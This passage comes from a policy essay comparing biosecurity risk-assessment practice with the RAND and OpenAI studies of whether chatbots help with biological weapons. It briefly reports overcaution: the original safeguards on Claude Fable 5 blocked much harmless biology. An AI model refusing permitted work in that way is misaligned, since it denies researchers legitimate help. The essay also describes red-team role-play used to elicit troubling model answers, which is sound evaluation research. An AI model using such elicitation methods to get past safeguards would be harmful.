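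One reading of this history is that AI companies had a problem in biology and hired people who already knew how to study it. Gryphon's record supports this reading. Years before ChatGPT, NIH paid for its gain-of-function analysis and the Department of Homeland Security paid for its study of laboratory techniques, so its staff did not learn from effective altruists that biological knowledge could be misused.

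The rival reading is that funders and staff close to effective altruism decided to link AI with biological weapons, and specialists took up the subject because funding was available. This explains some things that the first reading does not. Gryphon and SecureBio both began their AI work because developers asked for it, and Open Philanthropy classed its gifts to RAND as AI grants. The movement had also long been concerned about both pandemics and AI, so a risk that combined them was bound to attract its attention.

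The dates suggest that this line of research began before the gifts to RAND. OpenAI was recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and Gryphon was working with developers by February 2023, two months before the first RAND gift in the table.

RAND's result is also evidence against the claim that donors dictated the conclusion, since a funder worried about AI would be unlikely to want such a reassuring report. But donors can influence which questions researchers ask without influencing the answers. Funding a study of chatbots and biological weapons draws attention to the subject even if the study finds nothing, and it may leave less attention for laboratory accidents or the unfinished work on benefits.

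The two readings also overlap, because Open Philanthropy had also supported biosecurity for years. Some of the expertise that AI companies later drew on may have survived because of its grants. That makes it difficult to divide people into independent professionals and funded advocates, although Gryphon's two government studies show that at least some of the expertise had another source.

Most likely, AI companies and donors concerned about AI decided in 2023 that the question was worth funding, and Gryphon's specialists, who had learned their trade largely on government contracts, then helped turn it into tasks and scores. The evidence is good for Anthropic and OpenAI, which clearly started the work themselves, but thinner for RAND. Cruz asked RAND to identify staff whom other organisations had paid since January 2021, but he did not ask who had paid for the chatbot experiment.

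## What the AI studies took from biosecurity and what they left out

Gryphon Scientific worked on both RAND's and OpenAI's experiments, so its staff could easily have carried methods over from their gain-of-function analysis. The published evidence that they did is strongest for OpenAI's tasks and participant training, and weakest for the way RAND designed and scored its experiment. In the table, "documented" means that a contract, a citation or a stated method connects the two fields.

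| Practice | In biosecurity | In the AI studies | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring change against a baseline | Modified viruses against wild-type strains | Chatbot users against people with only the internet | Same people |
| Discounting published information | Gryphon's rule that a published method leaves no further risk | RAND's check of troubling answers against public sources | Resemblance; RAND cites other fields |
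| Dividing an attack into stages | The 17-stage event tree | Gryphon's questions for Claude and tasks for OpenAI | Documented |
| Expert scoring | Experts' probabilities in the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment | RAND's panel and OpenAI's graders | Documented for OpenAI; resemblance for RAND |
| Controlling information hazards | Dual-use review and redaction | Dual-use training and secret tasks | Documented for OpenAI; resemblance for RAND |
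| Red-teaming | The National Research Council's 2008 advice | RAND's attacker role-play | Resemblance; RAND cites other fields |
| Random assignment | None | Both experiments | None |

### RAND's citations

Mouton and colleagues cite Gryphon's gain-of-function analysis once, in a footnote to a sentence about the black cell, the team that had carefully read gain-of-function papers. The footnote refers readers to the analysis for information on the risks of that research. The analysis did not affect how RAND designed or scored the experiment.

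RAND's footnotes on method cite sources from outside biosecurity. They cite *Joint Planning*, a US military manual, for the format of the attack plans and RAND's own 1969 study for the Delphi procedure. The source for the adjudicators' discussion is a book on matrix games, a type of wargame in which players argue about whether a move would work. In their conclusion, Mouton and colleagues note that red teams have long tested information systems in cybersecurity, and say that AI needs similarly rigorous testing.

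RAND adapted its 9-point scale from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, whose manual it cites. In that method, a panel of experts rates medical treatments from 1 to 9. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean "inappropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 7 to 9 "appropriate", and RAND divided its own scale at the same points. RAND also cites NIH's guidance on scoring grant applications, which uses a 9-point scale where 1 is the best score. NIH had paid for the gain-of-function analysis, but this guidance is for grant applications in general.

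RAND's study used biosecurity literature for background, including histories of Aum Shinrikyo and of biological attacks. But its reference list omits both the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and the National Research Council's 2008 review, which had recommended red-teaming. The council wanted players who knew the adversary well, whereas RAND accepted some researchers without expertise in bioterrorism because it wanted to see whether a chatbot could supply that expertise.

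Mouton is an engineer, Lucas a political scientist and Guest a social statistician, which may explain why they drew on wargaming and the social sciences. Footnotes are incomplete evidence of influence, because people often use what they know without citing it. The report also calls Gryphon's staff "invaluable collaborators" in the design without specifying what they contributed. Still, the cited sources account for most of the scoring method, so uncited borrowing from biosecurity could explain little of it.

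### The baseline and what is already public

Casagrande led Gryphon's comparison of modified and wild-type viruses and later co-wrote OpenAI's study, so he may well have brought the idea of a baseline from one to the other. OpenAI made "improvement over existing resources" one of its three design principles, but the only earlier comparison OpenAI cites is RAND's.

Other people had the same idea. On 6 December 2023, Casagrande and Titus both gave statements to a Senate forum. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, Titus (2023) urged the forum to keep asking how much AI increases risk "compared to a baseline". Titus, who had been the Defense Department's first principal director for biotechnology, wrote that he asked every red team he met how much of a chatbot's information was already on the internet, and that as far as he knew nobody had yet made the comparison.

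In 2025, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also recommended judging a model's risk against search engines in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They cited a paper by AI researchers on open models for this, although their co-author Inglesby had worked on gain-of-function risk himself. Uplift researchers now also have their own literature to draw on. Gupta and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's experiment, the MIT classroom exercise and a RAND paper on trial methods.

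Random assignment came from experimental science. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued for it in agricultural experiments in the 1920s, and medical researchers adopted it widely after a British trial of a tuberculosis drug in the 1940s. Gryphon did not need random assignment in 2016 because it was modelling accidents that had not happened.

The wild-type baseline is also a less exact parallel than it first appears, because a wild virus is a hazard and the internet is a source of information. Gryphon's test of published methods is a closer parallel, since it concerned what a new paper would add to what an attacker could already read. Mouton and colleagues asked much the same about the chatbots' most troubling answers. For support, they cited a legal and technical paper on AI regulation and a remark by the AI researcher Deborah Raji that "this is stuff that you can literally Google".

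Both checks treat information as either public or not. In a footnote, RAND cites a Google Scholar search as evidence that detailed methods are available. The search shows that papers exist, but a novice would still have to choose the right one and understand it. Anthropic argues that an AI assistant differs from a website because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a web page can't help in real time when something goes wrong. Titus proposed measuring how accessible a model's information is online, which would replace the yes-or-no test with a scale. The controlled experiments improved on Gryphon's older test by measuring this accessibility indirectly.

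### Stages and secrecy

The division of an attack into stages has the clearest link to biosecurity. Casagrande told senators that Gryphon's questions for Claude covered, in turn, choosing an agent, acquiring it, growing it, formulating it and carrying out the attack. OpenAI's five stages follow nearly the same order. Gryphon wrote the task for each stage, but OpenAI does not say who chose the stages.

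The two fields used the stages differently. In the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path. OpenAI combined accuracy scores across the five tasks in some of its tests, but it never estimated the chance of completing a whole attack. Its tasks could not have supported that estimate because each concerned a different biological agent.

OpenAI also worried about the combined effect of many studies, since each developer that ran one would expose another group of people to dangerous information. Klotz had made a similar argument about the risk of accidents when many laboratories do the same work, but nothing suggests that OpenAI took the idea from him.

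RAND and OpenAI made different decisions about what to publish. OpenAI released its scores but withheld its task list and rubrics, much as NSABB had first wanted the H5N1 papers to be published with their conclusions but without the details. RAND printed excerpts from the troubling answers and edited the prompts to hide how its teams had obtained those answers. Printing the excerpts was consistent with RAND's view that the information in them was already public, but the decision is harder to defend if that view is wrong.

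### Benefits, consequences and absolute risk

Gryphon's gain-of-function study devoted one of its three parts to benefits. Neither RAND nor OpenAI measured how much a chatbot helps legitimate biology, although OpenAI's participants discussed the trade-off between benefits and risks during their training. Leaving out benefits is reasonable in an experiment on misuse, but it becomes a problem when a developer has to decide what to block. Blocking too much can do serious harm, as when the original safeguards on Claude Fable 5 stopped a great deal of harmless biology.

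Titus wanted economists, ethicists, healthcare providers and patients to help weigh the harm that restricting AI could do, an approach called violet teaming. He warned of a neglected "doomsday scenario" in which fear of AI holds back new medicines and food production. Walsh, the critic of the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Gronvall interviewed virologists in 2024 and reported some evidence of benefits in *Virologist Opinions* (2025). The virologists valued AI for saving time, analysing large datasets, writing code and helping non-native speakers describe their research. However, only 21 of the 84 people approached took part, and the study listed benefits without measuring them. Gryphon had also offered only judgments such as "critical" and "helpful", so the AI researchers had no finished method to borrow.

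The AI studies also lacked a model of consequences, which affects how to read RAND's scores. Mouton and colleagues' second scenario was the only one that required an agent that does not spread from person to person, and the adjudicators considered it the easiest biologically. With or without a chatbot, the cells in that scenario earned or tied for the best biological score in their group. RAND gave these plans the same weight as plans for agents that could spread, even though agents that spread could do far more harm. Pannu and colleagues would give priority to agents that could cause a pandemic, because the damage from the others is self-limiting.

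A complete estimate would need three quantities:

**Added harm per year = serious attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm from a successful attack**

An uplift study can inform only the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed, and only if someone can convert its scores into a probability. The Active Site trial came closer to measuring that probability by testing laboratory work instead of written plans, but it too left out the number of attempts and the resulting harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the field, similarly described existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency.

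The AI researchers can't fairly be blamed for failing to estimate absolute risk, since Gryphon had also failed when NIH asked it to. But they could have borrowed Gryphon's break-even method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises a serious attacker's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent, and that a government will accept at most one additional successful attack every 1,000 years. One serious attempt every ten years would reach that limit. Officials could then ask intelligence agencies whether attempts are likely to be rarer than that, which is easier to answer than how large an increase in the chance of success is dangerous.

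### Public advice and independent money

Gryphon presented its analysis to a federal advisory board whose job was to recommend a policy. RAND and OpenAI did not have to answer to a public body before announcing their conclusions. RAND sent its report to internal and outside reviewers, including the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, and OpenAI invited comments after publication.

NSABB's most recent review of dual-use policy shows what such a body can add. As Walsh and Gronvall recount, the White House requested the review in February 2022, and the board consulted experts, considered public comments and reported early in 2023. Many virologists objected that its proposals covered too much useful research, and some said the board lacked expertise in virology. The White House science office then asked for more comments, including on experiments done entirely on a computer, and the government released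 its policy in May 2024.

The process brought out objections that a private review might have missed, but it took more than two years. SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. At a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants complained that even existing tests lag behind the abilities of frontier models. A public board is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether to release a particular model. It could do more good by setting thresholds in advance. Pannu and colleagues want developers to link such thresholds to specific safeguards. NSABB could reasonably set them, since its charge now extends to AI models.

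Independence from the developer is harder to arrange. OpenAI commissioned and co-wrote a test of its own product. RAND paid for its experiment with gifts from supporters and operating income, according to its funding statement, but it also thanked AI laboratories for secure access to the models. NIH had a conflict of interest too, since it commissioned the gain-of-function analysis while funding the research under review. SecureBio and government institutes have since tested models before release, which makes the testing more independent, although they still depend on the developer for access.

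### Reviewing an experiment and testing a product

A serious objection to comparing the two fields is that a dual-use committee considers one project, with a named researcher and a stated purpose, before the work begins, while a chatbot's developer releases a product to many people whose purposes it does not know. Walsh and Gronvall note that existing dual-use rules govern how people apply a technology and do not restrict its development or distribution. They thought President Biden's 2023 order on AI was "somewhat at odds" with that approach.

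The objection is largely right about project review. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) favour reviewing some AI models before anyone builds them, but accept that general-purpose models are different. Their ability to help someone think of a biological weapon emerges without the developer intending it, so a committee reading a proposal could not easily foresee it.

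The objection applies less to decisions about publication, which biosecurity specialists also had to make. When NSABB considered the two H5N1 papers, the experiments were over, and the board was trying to judge what unknown readers might do with the results. A model with public weights is much like a published paper, because anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it. A chatbot on a company's own servers is different, because the company can monitor it, change it or ban a user, so the experience with H5N1 is most useful for open models. The objection also does little to weaken the comparison of research methods, because studies of experiments and products both need a baseline and a way of judging harm.

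### Proposals to review AI as dual-use research

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed classifying research on powerful generative AI, including LLMs, as dual use research of concern (DURC), but not prohibiting it. They adapted the seven DURC categories of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to AI. The category for disrupting immunity became one for outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking, and the category for altering an agent's host range became one for lowering costs so that more people could misuse the technology.

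The rewritten categories are analogies more than tests, because almost any capable LLM would fit most of them, whereas DURC was meant to pick out a small class of research from the rest of biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledged that dual-use policy works mainly through government funding, which the major LLM developers do not rely on, and that the benefits of a model with no specific purpose are hard to quantify. They also criticised earlier guidance for asking scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". They still saw symbolic and political value in the DURC label, and recommended standard benchmarks, independent red-teaming and clear rules for sharing responsibility among developers and users.

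Later proposals focused on biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The 2024 US policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. Pannu and colleagues turned that policy's categories of experiment into "capabilities of concern" that developers could test for before releasing a model. They advised against basing the tests on a list of pathogens, an approach that critics of the 2012 DURC policy had also found too narrow.

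Hanke and colleagues, who include Pannu and Inglesby, would start earlier. Their review works as follows:

1. A project needs review if the researchers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data.
2. Reviewers assess the risks and benefits separately.
3. They combine the two assessments and recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk.

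This plan avoids two of the problems that Grinbaum and Adomaitis described. Many biological models have a specific purpose, so their developers know what they are trying to build. Most developers are academics, so funders have some influence over them. Hanke and colleagues also restore the benefit assessment that the chatbot experiments lacked, though they offer no numerical way to combine benefits with risks. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models, which found that fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse.

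The weakest part of Hanke and colleagues' proposal is its trigger for review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for governing new pathogen data, cites "reasonably anticipated" as an example of the vague standards that made earlier dual-use policies hard to apply. Hanke and colleagues use the same phrase in their first criterion. In universities, they also rely on the lead researcher to report the project, as the DURC policies did. Their data criterion is better, because a committee can check a model's training data more easily than it can predict the model's outputs. The data proposal would also extend the rules to private companies, whereas Hanke and colleagues would begin with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory for the most dangerous models if the reviews prove useful.

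*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, supports assessing risks both before research begins and throughout the project. It recommends that reviewers consider safer alternatives, as Lipsitch and Galvani had asked for gain-of-function work. Continued review seems necessary for broad biological models because their abilities are harder to predict than those of single-task tools.

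Many of the virologists in Walsh and Gronvall's interviews would doubt that a committee could make the prediction. Most of those asked said they would need laboratory data before believing that a model could design a novel pathogen, and several complained that nobody had defined "novel pathogen". Almost none wanted a list of prohibited computer experiments. Their demand for laboratory data is reasonable, but producing the data could mean making the dangerous organism. Pannu and colleagues note that the US government has asked for tests on harmless substitutes to avoid this.

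The US policy of July 2026 leaves most computer-only research outside its review until someone plans to make the organism. For now, whether a biological model is reviewed before it is built depends largely on whether universities, funders and companies choose to review it.
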